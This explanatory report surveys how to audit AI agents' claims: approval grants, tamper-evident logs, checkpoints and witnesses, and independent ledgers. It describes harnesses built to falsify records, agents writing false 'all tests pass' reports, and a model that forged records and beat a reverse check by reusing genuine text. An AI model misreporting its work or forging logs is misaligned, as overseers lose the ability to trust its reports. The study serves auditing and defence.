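Zhao adapts this from professional assurance work, in which practitioners check for suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before they accept a job. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it names none of the four.

"The payments service is repaired and all tests pass" is too vague to check. A user could instead ask for a guarantee that all 40 tests from before the repair ran and passed on the delivered version of the code, according to the output and exit status saved by a build server the agent cannot control. A failed, skipped or altered test would refute it.

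An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action violated the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as an approval, the log that should contain that item must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

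Zhao also works out what would settle six claims that companies often make:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Version identifiers from the run for the model, tools and controls, matched with the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | The agent's log, compared in both directions with an independent record | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
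| A person approves every external transmission | A grant that covers each action and its details | What the person understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to records of actions and grants | Rules about meaning |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Integrity checks that rely on another party, and an independent record | Proof that nobody can tamper with the log, and events that no second record covers |
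| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, a repeatable run, and results for each data source against a trivial baseline | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

### One claim about external emails

Zhao's worked example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the firm's policy, each of these emails must be covered by a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorization server. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

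The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs every external email that passes through it. The example then considers five states of this evidence.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration does not record what the agent sent, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

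In state B, all three records agree about one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later to the approved recipient with the approved attachment, so this email complied. The March claim remains unsupported until the auditor has matched every other delivery the same way.

In state C, the agent's log shows that the user used the chat window to confirm an email to a press address. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's log contains no grant for it. If the server's log is complete for the period, this one email disproves the March claim.

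State D looks similar, but its verdict is undecidable. The agent's log has no record of a grant for another email, and the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. The grant may have existed, so it would be a mistake to find that the email broke the policy. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate problem.

In state E, the agent's log is signed and passes every integrity check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for this email, but the policy covers only emails the agent sent. The verdict is therefore undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

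### Two histories with the same log

These verdicts are so cautious because different histories can produce the same log. Suppose the payments agent issues two refunds, both with grants, and logs them. In a second possible history, it issues and logs the same two refunds, but also issues a third without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, but the claim "every refund had a grant" is true only in the first.

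An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Zhao proves this for any two possible histories that leave the same records, provided the claim is true in only one of them.

An agent's own log therefore can never support, by itself, a claim that the agent took no unapproved action. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another in which the agent also took an unapproved action and did not log it. Signing the log entries or depositing a fingerprint of the log with an outside party does not help, because the signatures and the fingerprint would be the same in both histories.

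Support therefore requires something that would have revealed the missing action. The usual solution is a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own account of the agent's actions. The card processor's list would show the third refund and so distinguish the two histories.

Refuting the claim that all the agent's refunds were approved takes much less evidence than proving it. If the processor's records show that the agent made a refund and a complete log of grants contains no approval for it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records, and the auditor does not need to see any other refund.

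A second writer may still not be enough for customer support. If the agent can also repay customers by bank transfer, the card processor's list misses those payments. Shaw cites a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, which states that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record. That assurance has to come partly from how the operator built the system, for example by giving the agent credentials only for the card processor.

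### Why a click is weaker than a grant

In state C, the user's click on a confirmation did not count as approval, even though the click may have been genuine. One reason is that the chat window, which recorded the click, is part of the software under audit. An auditor who doubts the agent's log has the same reason to doubt that record. The authorization server, by contrast, is outside the agent's control and keeps its own record.

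A grant can also specify what the person approved, whereas a confirmation may show only that someone clicked "Send". If the grant names the recipient and the attachment's hash, the gateway's record can show whether the agent changed the address or the file after approval. In the payments case, the grant should name the order, the amount and the card, because a click on "Allow refunds" would cover a refund of any size.

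*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a proposal since adopted by an IETF working group, makes the same distinction. The July text says that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that software must tie them to a grant from the authorization server (IETF, 2026). The server could, for instance, send a request to the user's phone, so that the approval never passes through the agent. The proposal also describes short-lived permissions for a single transaction, which a service cannot reuse with a different amount. It says that confirmations in the middle of a task may need further design work.

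The same text sets minimum contents for audit logs, including who acted, what they requested and when. Zhao notes that the list omits details such as the recipient. An operator could meet the minimum and still be unable to show that its agent followed the email policy.

A click or a grant does not show what the person understood, since someone who receives fifty requests a day may approve them all without reading them. Zhao therefore recommends letting a person approve a limited batch that an auditor can still check, such as several named documents for one recipient.

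### Where the framework falls short

The argument assumes that the second writer accurately records everything that passes through it. This is a strong assumption, given the silent failures that Dip and colleagues found in online services. For example, a card processor that is independent of the agent can still show a pending refund as finished.

Independence is also a matter of degree. In the email example, other teams at the same firm run the authorization server and the gateway. This separation protects the firm from its agent, but a customer in a dispute with the firm has less reason to trust those logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. They use the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade.

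Zhao also assumes that an agent may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. This assumption fails for real transcripts, as the faked tool calls cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* show. The argument about support still holds, because an agent's log is even less reliable if the agent can also invent entries. The argument about contradiction is weaker where it relies on the agent's own entry, as in state C, where that entry shows that the agent, and not a person using its account, sent the email.

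The email case is constructed, and nobody has tested whether auditors who use the method reach better verdicts. Zhao suggests planting known violations in complete records, then deleting entries and counting how often the auditors' verdicts are right. The method also doesn't measure how serious an exception is. One missing grant among 10,000 contradicts the claim as fully as 5,000 missing grants would, so a user also needs to know how many exceptions there are and how harmful they are.

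The framework can't check rules about meaning. It can check whether a grant named the right recipient, but not whether an email "discloses no identifying information". In the payments case, it can check whether 40 named tests passed. To judge whether the repair is good, someone has to read the code or turn more of what "good" means into tests.

### Matching the guarantees to the stakes

The PCAOB standard requires more evidence as risk rises, but more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. Neither Nian and colleagues nor Zhao sorts requirements by stakes, so the following division is an inference from their work.

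For low-stakes work that the user can easily undo, such as a bug fix on a developer's own computer, freshness and access matter most. The developer should be able to rerun the tests on the delivered code and open the log if something looks wrong. It also helps to know whether a line came from pytest or the model. A signed log adds little if the developer holds the only copy and has no one to convince. Clicking to approve a change is enough if Git can restore the old files.

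For work that moves money, exposes private data or destroys records, the user should ask for all seven guarantees. Authorization matters most because it is the only one that can prevent harm, provided the service checks the grant before it acts. For real refunds, that means a grant naming the order and the amount, a list from the card processor to compare with the agent's log, and a later check that the money arrived. Before the run, the user should also agree with the operator on who keeps each record, for how long, and how to obtain it, because missing details can't be recovered later if no one recorded them.

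## How tamper-evident logs work and what they leave unproved

An operator can usually edit the log it keeps. If the payments developer disputes what the agent saw, a plain text log is weak evidence, because anyone with access could have changed "3 failed" to "0 failed" without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log links its entries mathematically, so a later change shows up when someone checks the links. This can assure the user of the log's integrity, but whether it protects the user against the operator depends mostly on what people outside the operator's control have kept.

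### A chain of four entries

Tamper-evident logs rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a very different one. Researchers have not published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to find an input that produces a given hash.

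In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta introduced the idea in 1991 as a way to date digital documents, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020).

Suppose the harness logs the payments run in four entries. In this example, short invented codes stand in for the real hashes, and each entry's own hash covers both its content and the previous hash:

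| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent edits the refund code | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent runs pytest | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Pytest prints "3 failed, 37 passed" | b204 | 59fa |
| 4 | The agent reports that the service is repaired | 59fa | e83d |

Suppose someone now changes "3 failed" to "0 failed" in entry 3. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash gets a different value, say 1d66, which doesn't match the stored 59fa. If the forger replaces the stored hash with 1d66, the mismatch moves to entry 4, which still lists 59fa as the previous hash. The forger can update that value too, but then entry 4 has a new hash, say 90ab.

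There is no entry 5 to contradict the new value, so the forged chain passes every internal check. The only remaining difference is its last hash, called the head, which is now 90ab instead of e83d. A reader who never saw the original head cannot tell that the chain has changed.

### Rewriting the chain or cutting off its end

Anyone who controls the whole of a log protected only by a plain hash chain can rewrite it, because recomputing the chain requires no secret and very little time. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own software, which screens AI agents' plans for editing genomes. The software's hash chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without full access, but not a rewrite by an administrator.

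Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the operator deletes entries 3 and 4, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, because nothing in them depends on what came later. The log then looks like the record of a run that stopped after the agent started the tests. Shaw's weakened database lost its newest entries in the same way.

The operator could sign each head with a secret key, which would stop outsiders from forging one. The operator could still rewrite the chain and sign the new head. But if the developer had saved the signed head e83d, and the operator later presented a signed head 90ab for the same four entries, the two signatures would prove that the operator had vouched for two different histories.

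That saved head is a simple checkpoint. A checkpoint normally contains the number of entries and the head hash, and it protects the user if someone outside the operator's control keeps it. Suppose the developer receives "4 entries, e83d" right after the run. The edited chain fails the check because its fourth entry has the hash 90ab, and the shortened chain fails because it has only two entries. If the log later grows to 50 entries, an auditor can still check the first four by recomputing the chain up to entry 4 and comparing the result with e83d.

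A checkpoint protects only the entries it covers. If the developer's last checkpoint covered only entries 1 and 2, both the edited and the shortened logs would pass, since neither changes those entries. The interval between checkpoints therefore determines how long the operator has to rewrite recent entries.

A company called Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and the *New York Times* has printed its current hash. To hide a change to anything the hash covers, someone would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

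### Destroying old keys

Even an honest operator may lose control of its server to an intruder. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* described a way to protect the entries written before such a break-in. This protection is now called forward security.

The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code that covers the chain so far. It then hashes the key to produce the next one and destroys the old key. An intruder who breaks in after entry 4 finds only the key for entry 5 and cannot derive the earlier keys from it. The intruder can change "3 failed" in entry 3 but cannot produce a valid code for the new text. The trusted machine can detect the change because it can recompute every key from the starting key.

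The intruder can also delete entries or the whole file. But they cannot write valid replacements, so the trusted machine discovers the loss the next time it receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can only detect deletion, and that preventing it requires a physical medium such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. If the two machines always have a fast and reliable connection, the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it is written.

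Forward security depends on the logging machine following the protocol until the break-in. An operator who plans to cheat from the start can keep the old keys instead of destroying them. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore assume that the logger is never trustworthy and require it to keep proving to outside auditors that the log is consistent.

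### Short proofs from a tree

With a simple chain, an auditor confirming that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries may need to process every entry between that one and the checkpoint. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

The harness hashes each of the four payments entries, giving h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. Hashing h12 and h34 together gives the root. A change to any entry changes the root, so a checkpoint can store the root instead of the head of a chain.

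To let the auditor confirm the test output, the operator sends entry 3 together with h4 and h12. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If this matches the root in the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log in exactly that form. If the operator changes the entry to "0 failed" before sending it, the roots won't match. This is called an inclusion proof, and the auditor can check it without reading the other three entries.

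Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, a proof needs at most 20 hashes, because 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes, which matches the figure in the documentation of Quipu-Log, a logging library. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach produced proofs of about 3 KB, where a hash chain might require 800 MB.

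A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the payments log grows from four entries to seven. The old root covers the first four, so the operator sends a single hash that covers the three new ones. If hashing the old root together with that hash gives the new root, the first four entries are the same as before.

Other sizes can require more hashes. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example in which going from three entries to seven takes four hashes. The maximum for a million entries is 21. The specification also uses different prefixes when hashing entries and when hashing pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

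RFC 9162 describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. If someone obtains a false certificate for a bank's site, the bank can find it in the logs. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to include that certificate. If the log later cannot produce an inclusion proof, the promise is evidence against the log's operator.

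These checks work in practice. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes a log called Yeti 2022 in which a single bit flipped, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. An outside monitor computed a root from more than 65 million certificates and found that it differed from the one the log had published. The operator could not construct a certificate to fit the wrong hash or replace a root that other people already held, so the log could not be repaired and stopped accepting entries.

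The mismatch showed that something was wrong but not whether anyone had tampered with the log. The log's operator then reported that one entry had changed by a single bit. Andrew Ayer, who ran the monitor, confirmed this by flipping the bits of the correct hash one at a time until the result matched the published tree. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 and attributes only one to a security compromise. Most of the others had engineering causes, such as unsuitable storage. A developer whose agent's log fails a check should therefore consider a software fault before accusing the operator of fraud.

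Somebody also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can change it without risk. In their design, whoever submits an event must immediately pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors, and at least one auditor must be honest. According to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, even a full recalculation is no use without saved roots, because the operator could have rebuilt the whole tree around a false entry.

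### Where to keep the checkpoint

An operator can also maintain two versions of a log. It might show the developer a version with "3 failed" and an insurer a version with "0 failed", each with its own root and valid proofs. Both versions would pass verification, so the developer and the insurer would discover the difference only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the operator of a Certificate Transparency log could do this, and so treat each log as a trusted third party.

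Witnesses reduce this risk. As transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains, a witness stores the latest checkpoint it has signed and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. A witness that has signed the original root for the four payments entries would refuse to sign the forged one. According to the specification *tlog-cosignature*, users can require signatures from several witnesses before they accept a root. An August 2026 Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, proposes a similar arrangement for logs that operators keep themselves (Mih, 2026).

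Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several places to commit a checkpoint. The main difference is whom the user has to trust:

| Place | Whom the user must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage, often the operator itself | An insider may be able to get around the restriction or replace the device |
| Timestamping authority | The authority, its clock and its signing key | The operator can get timestamps for two versions and show only one |
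| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough independent witnesses | Without witnesses, different users may see different versions |
| Public blockchain | The network, to remain available and keep its history | Users must know which account belongs to the operator |

A timestamping authority signs a hash of the log together with the time, which proves that the log existed in that form by then. The authority usually doesn't compare the hash with earlier ones from the same operator. An operator could therefore get timestamps for both the true log and a false one, and later discard the timestamp for the true log. A user who received each timestamp when it was issued could expose this.

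Write-once storage can protect a company from its own staff, but a customer in a dispute with the company would still have to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which still require trust in the operator when the operator runs them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when two organisations have agreed on an auditor. They recommend a blockchain when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. Few users of coding agents are in that position. The payments developer could have the operator email a signed checkpoint after each run.

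### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these techniques in a prototype for AI agents, published in September 2026. For each action, the recorder saves eight fields, shown here for an invented refund:

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Refund $20 on order 118 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules checked, their version and the verdicts | Refunds under $50 allowed |
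| Human approval | Who approved it, what they saw and when | The developer, at 10:02 |
| Execution | The exact command or request sent | The request to the card processor |
| Effects | What the tool returned or changed | "Refund accepted" |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent used and the environment it acted in | A customer's complaint; the live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's and tools' software | The version of the refund tool |
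| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | The main agent, for refunds only |

The recorder stores intent and execution in separate fields, so an auditor can see whether the agent's software sent a different amount from the one the model proposed. The effects field contains what the tool returned, not the agent's interpretation of it. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

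The recorder links the events in a hash chain. After every 100 events in the main configuration, it builds a Merkle tree over that batch, called an epoch. It then hashes the tree's root together with the result from the previous epoch:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the root for epoch t, H is the hash function and ‖ means the two values are joined. The recorder publishes R_t on a blockchain with a pointer to the previous value, a step known as anchoring. If the operator later deletes a whole epoch, the next one points to a value whose events are missing. None of the events' contents go on the blockchain.

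The recorder can encrypt each event's contents with a separate key. It derives these keys from an epoch key, which it derives from a master secret. If a dispute concerns three events out of a thousand, the operator can give the auditor three keys. The auditor decrypts the contents, checks that their hashes match the ones in the log, and learns nothing about the contents of the other 997. This selective disclosure works only while the operator keeps the epoch keys private, because a court that obtained one could decrypt every event in that epoch.

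The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging without any protection. The protection therefore added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the totals as additions. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close an epoch and sign a transaction. Even that delay is negligible in a test run that lasts minutes.

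Anchoring 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and projected the fees, assuming a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. More frequent anchoring costs more but leaves less time for tampering:

| Events per anchor | Cost for 100,000 events on layer 2 | Longest unanchored period at one event per second |
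|---|---|---|
| 10 | $22.95 | 10 seconds |
| 100 | $2.30 | 100 seconds |
| 1,000 | $0.23 | About 17 minutes |

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions to test whether the changes could be detected. A fork occurs when the recorder produces two histories that share a beginning and then diverge.

| Kind of tampering | Chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and anchors |
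|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deletion | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The verifier could not detect changes to the last event from the chain alone, because no later event includes its hash. It could detect them with the trees, because the recorder had already saved hashes of the events in that epoch. Both branches of a fork are valid, so the verifier could detect a fork only by comparing the log with the anchored roots.

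The chain alone would do worse against a determined operator than it did in these tests. The results imply that the simulated forger left the later hashes unchanged, since a forger who recomputed them all would have passed the chain's checks. Such a forger could also rebuild the trees, so only the anchors protect against someone who controls the whole log.

The separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search of plain logs for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured fields returned only the correct match. This benefit comes from how the recorder organises the data, not from the cryptography. Most of the tests used synthetic events, the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the queries, and the prototype has not yet been tested in a real dispute.

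### Halo-record

Developers can already use similar tools, such as Halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan. It takes one line of code to install and adds an entry to a hash chain for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. In *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), Kuan said that the users so far were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He expects demand to grow because of insurers and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that he said now requires tamper-evident logging.

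PyPI's *halo-record* describes the package's audit trail as one that "the vendor runs but cannot edit". It also says that a chain held only by the vendor proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries, but not that they are all there. Readers of brian_kuan's *Show HN*, the project's announcement on the forum Hacker News, rightly asked why a vendor who could delete entries and reseal the chain could not also edit them. The package description says that a vendor can hide a deletion by resealing the chain, and resealing would hide an edit too. Without an outside checkpoint, the chain protects only against people who cannot rewrite the whole file.

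Halo-record has an optional witness, which stores the number of entries and the head hash but none of the entries' contents. The witness can reveal whether the vendor deleted or changed entries after a checkpoint. The package calls the result of this check a "completeness verdict", which overstates it, because the check cannot detect a tool call that the recorder never logged. The recorder also runs inside the agent's software, so a fault there can affect both the agent and its log.

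One reader objected that no well-known organisation hosts a witness. Kuan agreed that someone outside the vendor has to host one, and plans to fund the project with a hosted service. He also argued that customers could demand regular checkpoints as a condition of buying an agent, since they would notice if one didn't arrive. That seems sensible even without a special service, because a customer can store a count and a hash in a spreadsheet.

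### What the log cannot prove

A tamper-evident log proves nothing about events that nobody recorded, such as a refund left out of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their chain of epochs can reveal that a whole epoch is missing, but not that the recorder skipped an event within one. They suggest using attested hardware to run the software that forwards tool calls. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but the agent must also have no other route to the card processor.

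The log also does not show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, and its own hash chain verified every time.

Log entries written after an intruder takes over the machine are doubtful, because the intruder then decides what goes into the log. Schneier and Kelsey observe that no security measure can protect those entries, and Agent Flight Recorder has the same limit. An auditor may not know when the break-in happened. Without forward security, the auditor should rely only on entries covered by an outside checkpoint made before the earliest plausible date of the break-in.

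A checkpoint also cannot restore lost information. If the operator loses the contents of entry 3 or refuses to hand them over, the hash proves that an entry existed but does not show whether it contained "3 failed". The developer's agreement should therefore require the operator to keep the contents, the proofs and any decryption keys, and to store a copy somewhere other than the machine that runs the agent.

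## Records kept outside the agent's software

A hash chain can show that nobody changed a log after the harness wrote it, but the harness still controls what goes into the log. A second writer outside the harness removes that dependence. In *Hearsay*, first released in September 2026, Dai and colleagues tested this on several hundred runs of coding agents. A later version added runs from November.

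### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

Dai and colleagues began by auditing the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks keep an append-only audit log, and one of these logs has a checksum, but the software that writes the log also computes the checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source code is not public.

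A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company reached the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave partial credit to the remaining one. People checked a sample of verdicts on other properties but none on this one, so this result depends on the agreement between the two models.

One of the sixteen, the widely used SWE-agent, was already losing information. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. The model receives the rejection message, but the saved record contains neither that message nor the rejected reply. The same happens when a call includes an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. In 28 unmodified runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the 28 records lacked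 at least one.

SWE-agent had refused nearly all the missing calls, so these gaps hide what the model tried to do rather than changes it made. They would still mislead an auditor checking whether an agent had attempted something forbidden. Of the 365 records in the study that nobody had altered, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reader who has only the record cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

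The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, another coding agent, and modified aider to falsify that record. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a closing passage, which the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and everything passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider had written to the record.

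### What readers can tell from a record

A careful reader of a record might notice problems that a hash chain cannot detect. Dai and colleagues tested this by running five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Eight tasks recreated faults from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

Readers received the harness's record and two items from the researchers: the failing test's output from before the run and the final change to the code. They had to name the fault, quote their evidence and say whether anyone had altered the record. A quotation counted as corroborated if it came from anything except the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it includes tool output that the harness itself had saved.

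| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence corroborated | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

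The record helped, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs when it had only the final code. With the record, Sonnet did equally well whether or not it had the two items from the researchers.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence, overrating it by 18 to 55 percentage points. In one record, a tool reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks passed. Only a quotation from the tool's message counts as corroborated, because the agent wrote the other statement itself. Five people classified 100 of the quotations and agreed with the researchers' automatic rule on 82.

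The researchers made the altered records by copying 115 records and removing, changing or inventing one item in each copy. A change might turn a failing test result into a passing one. They refined their method until a Claude model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one, so the detection rates apply to careful forgeries. Gemini flagged most of the altered copies, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched ones, so an auditor could not rely on its warnings. The people raised fewer false alarms than Gemini or DeepSeek but missed nearly two thirds of the alterations.

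Missing material was especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and to 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek objected to faithful records more often than to incomplete ones. Both did much better with the invented passage. Sonnet flagged it all 14 times and DeepSeek flagged it 11 times. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted the invented passage as the agent's own report every time.

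### Two accounts of the same run

Every harness has to call the model and act on the environment, so Dai and colleagues recorded what happened at both points. A process outside the harness writes these recordings to a log, called a ledger.

A proxy forwards every request to the model and saves both the request and the reply. The harness normally returns tool outputs to the model in its next request, so the proxy captures those outputs as the model received them. The agent runs in a sandbox that logs every process that starts and every file that changes. In later experiments, the sandbox also logged each process's exit status. A separate program copies the harness's record during the run, which exposes any later edit to the file.

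After the run, a script divides the harness's record into items, such as a passage of model text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool output, and compares them with the ledger. An omission check looks for ledger items missing from the record. A reverse check looks for items that the harness invented or changed, which appear in the record but not in the ledger.

Suppose the payments agent runs its tests, and pytest prints "3 failed, 37 passed". The harness sends this output to the model, so it enters the ledger. If the harness omits the output from its record, the omission check reports the omission. If the harness records "0 failed, 40 passed" instead, the reverse check finds no matching item in the ledger.

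Some genuine items also lack a match. For example, when a run ends because the agent has submitted its work, the output of the last command stays in the record but never goes back to the model. The reverse check would flag this output as invented, so the researchers added seven kinds of exemption. They defined each by an item's place or structure in the record, because a forger could copy any wording that the check ignores. Each record format also needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to divide it into items, and the rest of the system takes about 230 lines.

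The comparison can reveal false reporting by the harness, but not by the model. If the model receives test output showing three failures and writes that all 40 tests pass, that sentence appears in both the ledger and the record, so neither check flags it. To catch the false claim, someone has to compare it with the test output or with what the environment side recorded.

Records kept by the environment can also help when the agent can't observe something. If a pipe hides pytest's exit status from the agent, a log of each process's exit status would still show the error.

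### Results on records the checks had not seen

The two checks caught all 28 of aider's false records. For a harder test, Dai and colleagues repeated the runs using other models in the agents, altered the new records and ran the checks on one record at a time, as an auditor would receive them.

| Runs | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
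| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the DeepSeek runs makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these involved a final tool output that never went back to the model. An operator who adopts the method for a new harness can therefore expect many false alarms until someone has studied that harness's record format.

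For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before any record existed. The reverse check then flagged no unaltered record. It was strict enough to detect mismatches, since it flagged all 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared them with the ledger of a run on a different task. The omission check correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from all 15. It missed four other SWE-agent records with dropped calls.

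The scoring script that the researchers had prepared could not properly read the database export from one of the last two harnesses, and it counted only 3 of 8 omissions as found. They fixed this afterwards, which raised the count to 8 of 8. The total of 52 includes the corrected count.

They also asked a DeepSeek model to beat the checks. Given the rules, the exemptions and the relevant ledger entries, it added one fabrication to each of 100 records. The 65 attempts that used new text all failed, but the 35 that reused a genuine passage succeeded because the reverse check tested only whether the text had appeared somewhere in the ledger. In the payments case, a forger could copy a real "40 passed" from before a code change and place it after the change.

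The researchers had already built a stricter version, which lets each item in the ledger account for only one item in the record. The first 50 forgeries exposed a loophole in this version, which the researchers fixed with one line of code. It then caught all 50 forgeries in the next round, although the DeepSeek model had information about the repair. The stricter version also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from the coding agent Cline.

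### When the harness deceives the model too

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it puts in the record. That information then passes through the proxy into the ledger, so the ledger and the record match.

Dai and colleagues built such a harness and ran it on all fourteen tasks. In 11 runs the task's test failed, and each time the harness replaced the output with a passing result before it reached the model or the record. The environment side had logged the test program's real exit status, which exposed the replacement in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

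The agents fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs anyway, so only two ended with a false impression of success. In both, Sonnet correctly judged from the record alone that the fault remained. It changed its answer after also receiving the ledger, because it accepted the false test result in the ledger's model traffic.

Adding the ledger did not help the models much in the ordinary runs either. It changed how often they named the fault by at most about two points in the original runs, and Sonnet did six points worse with it in the GPT-5.5 runs. The ledger is useful mainly because a program can compare it with the record item by item.

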